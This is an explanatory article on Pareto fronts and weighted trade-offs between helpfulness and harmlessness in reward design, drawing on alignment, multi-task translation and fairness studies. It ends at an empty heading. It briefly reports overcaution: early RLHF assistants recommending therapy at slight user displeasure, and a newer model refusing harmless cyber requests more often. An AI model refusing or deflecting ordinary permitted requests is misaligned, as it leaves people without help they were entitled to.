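# Estimating and evenly covering the trade-offs between conflicting objectives in alignment and reward design

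## What is a trade-off front?

A trade-off front is the set of best available compromises between conflicting goals. Its technical name is the Pareto front, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Engineers face one when a dam should generate as much power as possible without flooding the towns around the lake, and AI developers face one when an assistant should be as helpful as possible without helping people do harm. Usually no single design is best for everyone. Each design on the front is best for somebody, and any design off it can be replaced by one that is better on at least one goal and no worse on the others.

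An assistant that should be both helpful and harmless is the standard example in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The two goals often conflicted, because an assistant that was too cautious gave safe but useless answers and one that was too eager helped people cause harm. Scoring models trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other.

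Helpfulness and harmlessness still partly conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on both goals often performs much worse than models trained on one. However, on the trickier helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise, the model trained on harmlessness did better than the one trained on helpfulness.

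### Five assistants and three survivors

Suppose a developer has five versions of an assistant and scores each from 0 to 10 on both goals. Each version is a *policy*, a rule that sets how likely the system is to take each possible action in each situation. Each goal is an *objective*, a quantity to maximize. A policy's pair of average scores is its *reward vector*.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
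|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 3 |

B scores higher than C on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so C is not on the front. E is not on it either, because D scores higher on both. The front consists of A, B and D. A has the highest harmlessness score, D has the highest helpfulness score, and any option that beats B on one score does worse than B on the other.

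A policy is off the front if at least one alternative is better for everybody. For E, that alternative is D. E can still be better than some policies on the front for a particular user, and one who cares only about helpfulness would prefer E to A.

With m objectives, write the reward vector of policy π as J(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₘ(π)). Policy π *dominates* policy π′ when

Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π′) for at least one.

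The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable reward vectors that no other achievable one dominates:

F = { J(π) : no achievable π′ dominates π }.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that any two policies can be ranked or tied on a single objective, but when there are several objectives, some pairs can't be ordered until someone decides which objective matters more.

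The same method of striking out dominated options works on real scores. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 28 language models, counting compressed versions separately, on 144 tasks that use simulated tools, such as changing a patient's prescription. Another language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, so it dominates GPT-5 mini, which scored 2.52 and 2.44. GPT-5 also dominates GPT-5.2, because they tie on helpfulness at 2.49 and GPT-5 is safer (2.62 against 2.40).

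Only four of the 28 are on the front: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Qwen 3 14B (2.73 and 1.80) and a compressed Qwen 3 32B (2.81 and 1.73), the last two in their "thinking" modes. The exact membership is somewhat uncertain because some of the margins are a few hundredths of a point and the grader was itself a Qwen 3 32B.

### Weights

The front doesn't settle which of its points to use. The most common way to settle it is a *weight vector* w = (w₁, …, wₘ), a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each objective counts. Many papers call it a preference vector. Multiplying and adding gives the *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization:

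w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₘJₘ(π).

If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, A scores 9 − 7w, B scores 8 − 3w and D scores 5 + 3w. A scores highest when w is below 1/4, B when w is between 1/4 and 1/2, and D when w is above 1/2. C and E never score highest because other policies dominate them, and a dominating policy has the larger weighted sum if every weight is positive.

So maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a point on the front. If some weights are zero, it may not, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. For example, if only helpfulness had a nonzero weight, a sixth policy at (8, 1) would tie with D despite being worse on the other objective. A point on the front that maximizes the weighted sum for some weight vector is called a *supported point*. Some fronts also have points that do not maximize it for any weight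 vector.

A weight sets how much each unit of a score counts toward the total, but it is a poor guide to the share of each quality in the result. In the example, B and D tie under equal weights, even though they are quite different assistants.

### Where the policies come from

The usual way to produce a policy for a given reward is *reinforcement learning*. The learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a *reward* (a number scoring that step) and finds itself in a new state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat flips the heater at random. Over many trials it settles on something sensible, such as heating whenever the room is below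 70. The quantity it maximizes is the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything random, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A thermostat with two objectives would receive two rewards at each step, say one for comfort and one for energy saved. Doing the same sum separately for each gives the reward vector.

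Nobody can write down a formula for "helpful", so developers of language models use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which learns one. The state is now the user's prompt x and the action is a whole response y. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score r such that

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

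A lead of one point then means about a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Next, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's response probabilities have drifted from those of π₀, the model before this stage. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that score well without being good. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to π₀, which limits how much it can change to increase reward. The value of β varies a lot in practice. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and suspected they could have left the penalty out.

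To handle two objectives, developers can train two reward models and replace r with the weighted sum of their scores. Lee and colleagues point out that in the simplest version, every weight vector needs its own training run and its own copy of the model.

### Moving along a front and moving the front

Changing the weights selects a different point on the same front. A bigger model, better data or a different training method changes what is achievable and can move the whole front outward. We can distinguish these cases by checking whether the new policy dominates one that used to be on the front. If it does, either the front has moved or the old estimate of it was too low. If the new policy gains on one objective and loses on the other, it may only have moved along the same front.

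Bai and colleagues ran into both. Some of their early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which in effect changed the weights on the objectives. They traced the deeper problem to their data. Their workers had picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. They proposed collecting the best responses instead, which would be an attempt to move the front.

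A newly released model can also improve on one objective and get worse on another. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related test cases in its coding tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often. Neither model dominates the other on those two measures.

The results of one training method can fall short of the front itself, though they are easily mistaken for it. Plaut further trained four open-weight models on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, and on both at once. All the runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The changes in safety and helpfulness fell near one downward-sloping line, even when models were trained on both goals at once. The line accounts for 77% of the variation across all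 the runs (R² = 0.77).

That line may not be a true front, because better behaviour was recorded in the same benchmark. An agent that uses its tools to find out what is safe before acting typically gets full marks on both scores. It is unknown whether these fairly small models could have learned to do that. There was also less data for the combined goal than for either goal alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the trade-off was unavoidable.

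*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows a clearer outward move of the front. It compares two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to comply or refuse depending on the request's apparent intent. The other was rewarded for being as helpful as it could within the safety policy. The second model was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on the rest, and substantially more helpful. However, the team graded helpfulness only on responses already judged safe, so the two scores aren't fully separate.

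Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that most earlier methods only force compromises along a fixed front. Their own baselines only partly fit this claim. The starting model gave harmless answers 46.73% of the time, with a helpfulness win rate of 50%. Safety-only training moved these figures to 90.38% and 35.90%, and helpfulness-only training moved them to 30.00% and 68.32%, so each gained on one measure and lost on the other. But training on both kinds of data at once, with the pairs drawn from 16 sampled responses per prompt, reached 99.52% and 54.41%. That result dominates both the starting model and the safety-only one, even without the team's own method. Helpfulness stayed at 53–54% when they raised the number of samples to 32 and 64. They attribute that ceiling to the training prompts,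 which their method rewrites.

### Choosing before or after seeing the front

Someone has to pick a point on the front, and it matters whether they do so before or after training. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) gives the standard names for the two approaches. *A-priori* methods take the preferences before training and return one policy, while *a-posteriori* methods produce many policies and leave the choice until afterwards. Ordinary RLHF is a-priori. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *One Model for All* that it commits to a single average preference chosen by the developer, which users can't easily change later.

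Choosing the weights before training takes less computation and is the right approach when the weights are known. If the objectives are quantities of goods sold on an open market, the prices supply the weights. Otherwise the engineer guesses some weights, trains, looks at the result, adjusts the weights and repeats until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind" because nobody sees what the untried weights would have produced. Guessing is also hard because results don't change in proportion to the weights. For example, doubling the reward for power output may not double the power.

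Hayes and colleagues give the example of two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found better policies than the first. Hayes and colleagues also object to guessing the weights on political grounds. They argue that the government and the people living around a lake should decide how to run its reservoir, but an engineer who guesses the weights makes that decision for them.

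Choosing afterwards avoids the guess but needs points from all parts of the front. A user whose preferred compromise lies in an unsampled stretch can't choose it, and may not realize it exists. A partial sample also misleads users about how much of one objective they must give up to gain more of another. In the five-assistant example, going from A to B gains three points of helpfulness and loses one point of harmlessness. Going from B to D gains another three points of helpfulness but loses three of harmlessness. Anyone who had seen only A and B would think helpfulness could be increased with little loss of harmlessness.

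Published fronts can be sparse. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) plots its harmlessness–helpfulness fronts using five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, so they don't show the results of more lopsided weights.

### Covering a front, and spacing points evenly

Informally, a sample *covers* a front when every point on the front is close to a sampled point, and exact measures quantify how close. *Even spacing* means that neighbouring sampled points are equally far apart along the front. Neither property guarantees the other. Ten evenly spaced points on the harmless half of the front leave the helpful half uncovered, and a large enough sample can cover the whole front even when most of its points are clustered in one small region.

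The four surviving models in Plaut's scores are a poor sample by either standard. Ordered from safest to most helpful, the straight-line distances between neighbors are 0.16, 0.72 and 0.11. A developer who wanted a policy midway between GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 14B would find none, and the scores alone can't show whether such a policy is impossible or just missing from the list. The distances also depend on units. Grading safety out of 30 instead of 3 would make the middle one about ten times as wide.

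*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) treats even spacing along the front as the natural target when people will choose a trade-off after seeing the options. It shows that training at evenly spaced weights, the obvious approach, rarely produces this spacing.

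## How can sampling a few trade-offs mislead?

Suppose two training methods each produce three policies, which we score on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Most helpful | Middle | Most harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | (9, 2) | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| Method B | (8, 1) | (5, 5) | (3, 9) |

A beats B by one point on both objectives in the first two columns, but B beats A in the last column, by one point on helpfulness and two on harmlessness. Someone who compared only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that A is always better. The fronts cross, so a developer with access to all six policies should keep two of A's and one of B's.

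Sampling only a few weights can mislead in the same way. If helpfulness has weight w, B has the higher weighted sum when w is below 1/2, and A does when w is above 1/2. A researcher who tested 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would see A win every time. Repeating every run with new random seeds would make the result look more certain, but would still leave out the weights where B wins. This mistake is called *narrow sampling*, which means judging a whole front, or comparing methods, from points in only part of the front.

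Averaging over the whole table doesn't fix the problem. A averages 5.67 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while B averages 5.33 and 5, so A looks better and the crossing is no longer visible. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy gains one point under 90% of users' weights and loses one point under the other 10%, its average rises by 0.8, even though it serves the worst-off users worse than before.

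### Translation models

Training one network on several tasks involves a similar trade-off, because the tasks compete for the network's capacity. The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of the tasks' *losses*, which measure prediction error, so a lower loss counts as a higher score. Researchers have also proposed specialized optimizers. GradNorm adjusts the task weights during training, PCGrad removes the part of one task's update that conflicts with another's, and MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) looks for updates that make no task worse. The papers proposing these optimizers often reported clear gains over fixed weights.

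Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested those claims by first tracing the front that fixed weights could reach. Their main experiment trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They set the weights through the mix of training examples. If 30% of the examples are French, for instance, the French loss has weight 0.3 in the expected total. They tried nine French shares, from 10% to 90%, each with six learning rates (which set the size of each update), so one front took 54 models. They gave the specialized optimizers the same batch size and number of training steps, and their own search over learning rates.

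The results of all the specialized optimizers lay on the front already found with fixed weights. In most runs their task weights barely changed during training, so in effect they were using fixed weights too. The team had picked a small model to make the tasks compete harder, which should have favoured the specialized optimizers.

Because the optimizers reached different points on the same front, their ranking depended on how heavily the evaluation weighted each language. With 90% of the weight on French, MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad. With equal weights, both beat MGDA. If a benchmark reports only a single average, the method that ranks first might not do so under a different weighting. At every evaluation weight, a well-chosen mix of training examples did better than all of the specialized optimizers.

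They were also slow, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues found that this time was better used on a deeper model, since an ordinary model four times as deep ran at a similar speed and its whole front lay outside the small model's.

Replacing Chinese with German gave similar results, but replacing it with Romanian didn't. The team had about 610,000 Romanian examples and 41 million French ones. On the training data, the results formed a clear front, and the specialized optimizers again reached it. On new text the front disappeared, because a split of roughly 30 to 70 between the languages gave the best results on both. The specialized optimizers had settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. So a trade-off in the training scores may not exist in the scores that users care about, and a researcher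 who tried only equal weights would have missed the best model.

The useful weights can also fall in an unexpected range. On CityScapes, a set of street images, the two tasks were labelling the objects in a scene and estimating depth. The labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. Most of the front came from models with a labelling weight below 0.2, so a grid of weights from 0.2 to 0.8 would have missed most of it.

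### Undertuned baselines

A sampled point can also mislead by lying below the front its method could have reached. A poorly chosen learning rate is a common cause. Many papers try only three values, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and keep the best result. Xin and colleagues simulated nine searches of this kind, multiplying all three values by each whole number from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of the nine best results was six to seven times as large as the standard deviation from rerunning one good learning rate with different random seeds.

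If the baseline's grid happened to skip its good learning rates, a gain over that baseline could be several times larger than the variation between seeds and still vanish with better tuning. Researchers often rerun a model with several seeds and treat a gain as real if it exceeds the variation between runs, but this check would not detect the poor tuning.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the plain weighted sum and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. In the 2018 paper that brought MGDA to multi-task deep learning, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun reported 8.25% for MGDA and 9.62% for the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues searched a much wider range of settings and found the opposite order, with 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for the weighted sum. They suspect poor tuning, and also note that many published figures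 resemble their own validation errors, which were lower than their test errors.

Other work has mostly supported Xin and colleagues, at least for supervised learning. A concurrent study by Vitaly Kurin and colleagues also found that the weighted sum could match the specialized optimizers. Kurin and colleagues attributed this to careful regularization (measures against overfitting) and used equal weights throughout. Xin and colleagues disagreed about using equal weights, and the CityScapes result is good evidence that the weights matter. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which the weighted sum performed as well as specialized optimizers or better. It describes the main open problem as finding good weights efficiently, since the usual search takes many training runs.

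None of this proves that a weighted sum can reach every point of a front. That is guaranteed for convex problems, but training a neural network isn't one. Xin and colleagues also left open whether their finding applies to reinforcement learning.

The 2026 alignment papers give some reason to doubt that the translation result carries over to language models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* reports fronts outside those of a plain weighted loss, and *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rewards than a plain weighted sum. These results would be more convincing if the weighted-sum baselines had been searched as thoroughly as the one for translation. Lee and colleagues did part of such a search for a different baseline, training their own method and its strongest competitor at three learning rates each. The learning rate moved both fronts, but their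 method stayed ahead at all three.

### Fairness methods at matched levels

Research on fair prediction had a similar problem, with accuracy as one objective and equal treatment of groups as the other. Suppose a model predicts whether a household has a high income. For each pair of groups a and b, and for each true answer y (yes or no), we can compare how often the model predicts yes:

P(predicts yes | group a, truth y) − P(predicts yes | group b, truth y).

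The largest of these differences is the model's *gap*. A gap of zero means the model makes each kind of error equally often in every group. We can score fairness as minus the gap, so that both objectives are to be maximized.

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and two co-authors proposed a simple way to close the gap, called *postprocessing*, which takes a trained model's scores and gives each group its own cut-off for a yes. Hundreds of papers followed with more elaborate methods that were supposed to do better, including ones that changed the training data or the training itself.

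Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two faults in the usual comparisons, the first of which was narrow sampling. Researchers normally ran postprocessing with a gap of exactly zero between groups, partly because popular software offered no other setting, while many of the newer methods left some gap. Exact equality can force all but one of the groups to accept less accurate decisions, some of them made at random. These comparisons therefore tested postprocessing at the strictest point on its front and the newer methods at less strict points on theirs. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap, so they could compare methods at the same gap.

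The second fault was that the methods started from different models. A new method might look fairer at a given accuracy just because its underlying predictions were better. The proposed remedy, *unprocessing*, keeps a fair model's scores but resets the cut-offs to maximize accuracy with no limit on the gap. That gives the accuracy the model would have had without the fairness constraint. Researchers can then compare two models on accuracy alone, even if they had different trade-offs, and use postprocessing to bring the more accurate one back to whatever gap they want.

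Cruz and Hardt applied this to 11,000 trained models. They combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods wherever the software allowed it, and also used each type without a fairness method. They trained each of the resulting 20 combinations with 50 random settings, for 1,000 models per experiment. The 11 experiments used six datasets, which ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five came from a US Census survey and the sixth from a survey of medical spending.

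In each experiment, they chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They then postprocessed it to reach a series of fairness gaps in steps of 0.01 and tested everything on held-out data. On every dataset, this model's front matched or dominated all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. The result held with four racial groups and with only the two largest, where the gaps were smaller to begin with.

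The newer methods were still useful. On three of the five census datasets, one of them produced the most accurate model. That model gave more accurate scores, which postprocessing could then turn into any compromise. The improvement may have come from extra computation, since some fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard model.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where standard methods probably get close to the best possible predictions. In theory, postprocessing a nearly optimal model gives nearly optimal trade-offs, at least when error is measured by squared loss. Other researchers have constructed cases where postprocessing fails. The available models for images and text, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test, may be further from optimal.

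*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) supports the main result with a proof. The proof covers every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision, including rules that use group membership, and a wide range of fairness measures. It shows that the best compromises are always cut-offs on each person's estimated probability of success, set separately for each group. The position of the front depends on the population, the decision-maker's goals and the fairness measure, but not on how engineers build the system. The proof doesn't exactly match Cruz and Hardt's work, because their measure equalizes two error rates at once and can require random decisions, while the rules in the proof involve no randomness.

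The same proof shows that the simple recipe doesn't always work. Under some fairness measures, the front includes rules that accept people *below* a cut-off and so prefer those less likely to succeed. This can happen when the measure counts how much a decision helps or harms people, as with a treatment that benefits the sick and injures the healthy. Some earlier searches covered only rules that accept people above a cut-off, and Wilms and Heitz show that such searches can produce a front that is too low. A finer grid over the same rules won't find the missing points.

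This is also useful in discrimination cases, which can depend on whether a decision-maker could have met its goals with less inequality, that is, whether a better point exists that nobody sampled. Wilms and Heitz can calculate an outer limit for the front if they have good estimates of how success probabilities are distributed in each group. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model, so alignment researchers rely on the points they sample.

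### The weights that alignment papers sample

Three alignment papers from 2026 used quite different sets of weights. The table shows the weights on one of two objectives, and the other objective gets the remaining weight.

| Method | Weights sampled | What the grid can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACO, from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* | 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 | How methods compare when each objective has at least a fifth of the weight | Results at more lopsided weights |
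| MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1; 13 combinations for three objectives | Both extremes and the range between them | Whether the results are evenly spread; fine detail with three objectives |
| PLC, from Tan and colleagues | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | A wide range, with most detail from 0.5 to 0.7 | Results when one objective has all the weight; fine detail below 0.5 |

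RACO's grid runs only from 0.2 to 0.8, which the paper treats as the endpoints of the front. On one of its summarization tasks, RACO's lead over the other methods was largest at those two points, and the plotted fronts don't show whether the lead would keep growing or disappear beyond them. The comparisons by an AI judge cover even fewer points, with results at only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

Weights also aren't comparable across papers. A weight of 0.2 has more influence if that objective's scores vary more, as the street-image example showed. This affects RACO less because both of its objectives use the same form of loss. MAESTRO adds raw scores from separately trained reward models, so its middle weights may not produce balanced behaviour. However, its grid includes both ends, where a badly scaled objective would be easier to notice.

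PLC's grid covers a wider range than RACO's, but the paper's main table reports scores only for balanced preferences. Anyone reading that table alone would be judging the methods at one weight, much like the translation benchmarks whose winner depended on the average. Tan and colleagues also measure how close each method comes to a reference front, which they assemble from the best points of all the methods they ran. If every method missed the same stretch of trade-offs, the reference front would miss it too, and no method's score would drop. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted way to test how well responses follow a user's weights.

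Results from a thorough grid of trade-offs for one pair of objectives may not hold for another pair. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed ways of choosing training weights. Concentrating on balanced weights gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

More objectives also make a full grid much larger. With three objectives, weights in steps of 0.1 would give 66 combinations, about five times the 13 that Lee and colleagues evaluated. Even with two objectives, their eleven equally spaced weights can leave gaps of very different sizes along the front.

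## Why do evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results?

Equal changes in the weights rarely move the result equal distances along the front. In the five-assistant example, a developer who tried the evenly spaced helpfulness weights 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 would get A once, B once and D three times.

Each weight w gives a policy π_w that maximizes wJ₁(π) + (1 − w)J₂(π), and its reward vector J(π_w) is a point on the front. The spacing of the results depends on this map from weights to points.

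### Weights and slopes

Suppose the front is a smooth curve that bulges outward, with J₁ on the horizontal axis and J₂ on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a line of slope −w/(1 − w). The sum is largest where the outermost of these lines that still reaches the front touches it, and at that point the front has the same slope as the line. With equal weights the slope is −1, so the result is the point where gaining one more unit of J₁ would mean losing one unit of J₂. With w = 0.75 the slope is −3, and gaining one more unit of J₁ would mean losing three units of J₂.

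A weight determines the slope of the front at the chosen point, and that slope determines where the point lies. Where the front bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many different weights give nearly the same result. A small change in weight can move the result a long way where the front is almost straight.

Das and Dennis (1997) gave an early version of this geometric account in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Engineers had often noticed that even weights gave uneven points, including on fronts where a weighted sum can reach every point, and Das and Dennis explained this by the slope of the front. They also worked backwards from several assumed curves and found that evenly spread points often need very uneven weights.

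### Speed along the front

Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that drags a point along the front at a changing speed. They define three quantities:

v(w) = ‖ dJ(π_w)/dw ‖

s(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(u) du

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1)

The *traversal speed* v(w) is the distance the point moves per unit of weight. The *arc length* s(w) is the distance it has travelled along the front since weight 0. The *normalized arc length* Φ(w) is that distance as a fraction of the front's total length. If Φ(0.3) were 0.8, the weights from 0 to 0.3 would cover 80% of the front's length, leaving 20% for the weights from 0.3 to 1.

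Evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points only when the speed is constant, in which case Φ(w) = w. Otherwise, N + 1 evenly spaced points require the weights wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n from 0 to N.

The slope rule gives a formula for the speed on a smooth front. If κ is the front's curvature at the chosen point, then

v(w) = 1 / ( κ · (w² + (1 − w)²) ).

The term in w varies only between 1/2 and 1, so differences in speed of more than a factor of two must come from the curvature. On a quarter-circle of radius 1, where the curvature is constant, the speed doubles from 1 at the ends to 2 in the middle.

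These definitions assume that the point moves smoothly and never stops. Jiang and colleagues prove that the speed stays between a positive minimum and a finite maximum under conditions that include a smooth path of solutions and some conflict between the objectives at every weight. Each fraction of the front then corresponds to exactly one weight. The five assistants don't meet these conditions, because their result stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps.

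### Two responses and a KL penalty

Consider a prompt with only two possible responses. The first has rewards (1, 0) and the second has rewards (0, 1). The original model π₀ gives each response half the time, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1. If p is the probability of the first response after training, the training objective is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) − 0.1 · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

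p = σ( (2w − 1) / 0.1 ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Five evenly spaced weights then have these results:

| Weight on the first objective | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first response (approximate) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 |

The average rewards are (p, 1 − p), so p is also the position along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Two of the five results are almost at one end, two are almost at the other, and one is in the middle. To get probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a developer would need weights of about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555, so the middle half of the line corresponds to only 11% of the range of weights. Even with a finer grid, in steps of 0.1 as in the MAESTRO experiments, only three of the eleven results would have p between 0.1 and 0.9.

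Intermediate results are available only because of the KL penalty. Without it, any weight above 1/2 would always give the first response, any weight below 1/2 would always give the second, and every mixture would tie at exactly 1/2. A weaker penalty narrows the useful range of weights. The range that takes p from 0.25 to 0.75 has width β · ln 3, or about 1.1β. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, and rewards on this scale, that range would be about 0.001 wide.

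A stronger penalty makes the spacing more even but reduces the range of results. With β = 1, the five weights give probabilities of 0.27, 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.73 for the first response. These are nearly evenly spaced, but no weight can raise the probability above 0.73.

### What determines the speed

Jiang and colleagues solve the general version of this example, a *bandit*, which is a problem with one decision and no later states. For any number of responses y with rewards r₁(y) and r₂(y), the best policy is

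π_w(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y)) / β ).

They subtract the KL penalty from both objectives, so Jᵢ is the average of rᵢ minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). This makes the front bow outward, so the slope rule applies even to the two-response example, whose average rewards lie on a straight line. Let D(y) = r₁(y) − r₂(y) be the reward difference. The speed is

v(w) = (1/β) · √( w² + (1 − w)² ) · Var_w(D),

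where Var_w(D) is the variance of the reward difference when π_w picks the responses.

We can derive this in two steps. Raising w shifts probability towards responses with a larger D, and the average of D grows at the rate Var_w(D)/β. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives and cancels from their difference, so J₁ − J₂ grows at that rate too. Also, π_w already maximizes the weighted sum, so a tiny move along the front leaves that sum unchanged: w · dJ₁/dw + (1 − w) · dJ₂/dw = 0. Together these give

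dJ₁/dw = (1 − w) · Var_w(D)/β and dJ₂/dw = −w · Var_w(D)/β,

and Pythagoras' theorem gives the speed.

The square root stays between 0.71 and 1, and β is fixed during a sweep, so most of the change in speed comes from the variance. The variance is large while the policy divides its probability between responses that favour different objectives, and it falls towards zero as one response gets nearly all the probability. In the two-response example, the variance is 4p(1 − p), and the speed drops from about 7.1 at equal weights to 0.21 at w = 0.25, a factor of 34.

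A developer can't predict from the weights alone where the results will bunch up, because that also depends on which responses are available. Suppose we add a third response that scores 0.8 on both objectives and keep β at 0.1, with all three responses equally likely at the start. At equal weights, the policy now gives this compromise response 91% of the time, so the variance is small and the speed drops to about 0.64. The results therefore no longer change fastest in the middle of the weight range. The same five weights give average first rewards of 0.10, 0.50, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.98, a much better spread than before.

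For problems with many steps, Jiang and colleagues derive a similar but longer formula. To use it, a developer would need to know the best policy at every weight, which is what the training is meant to find. In practice, developers have to estimate the speed from policies they have already trained, and methods for correcting the spacing start from those estimates.

Their experiments measured how uneven the results were by dividing the largest gap between neighbouring points by the smallest. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent trades treasure against travel time, 16 evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of 17. In Fishwood, where the agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, the ratio was only 1.75, so evenly spaced weights were already adequate. In a car-control task, the ratio averaged 75, but with a standard deviation of 97 between runs.

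They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual accuracy. Six evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of 5.9, compared with about 74 in the two-response example, even though that example's KL penalty is twice as strong. The ratio is probably lower because a real model answers many prompts, each with its own tipping point. As the weight rises, the responses to different prompts switch at different weights, so the average changes more gradually.

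### Units

Units can also cause the bunching. Take the front (10 cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°, where the first objective has ten times the range of the second. The weighted sum is largest where tan θ = (1 − w)/(10w), which gives these points:

| Weight on the first objective | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 9.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
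| 0.75 | 9.99 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Four of the five points lie between 9.58 and 10 on the first objective, and nothing lies between 0 and 9.58. The largest gap is about 280 times the smallest.

If we measure the first objective in units ten times as large, this front becomes a quarter-circle. Five evenly spaced weights then put the points at angles of 90°, 72°, 45°, 18° and 0°, and the largest gap is only 1.4 times the smallest. So rescaling the objectives to similar ranges fixes most of the problem here. It would not help in the two-response example, where both rewards already run from 0 to 1.

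Without rescaling, the developer would have to give the first objective weights of only about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.19 to reach points at 67.5°, 45° and 22.5°. The street-image models, with their much larger labelling loss, had the same pattern.

Each of those three weights is roughly double the one before, which suggests that ratios between weights can matter more than differences. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) compares weights by ratio when selecting small sets of language-model policies. One weight vector can stand in for another only if every weight is within 40% of its counterpart, plus a small fixed allowance. By that rule, an even grid of 48 weight vectors for three objectives has too many points in the interior and leaves areas near the edges uncovered. In one of the paper's examples, evenly spaced weights produced nearly redundant policies.

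### Jumps between policies

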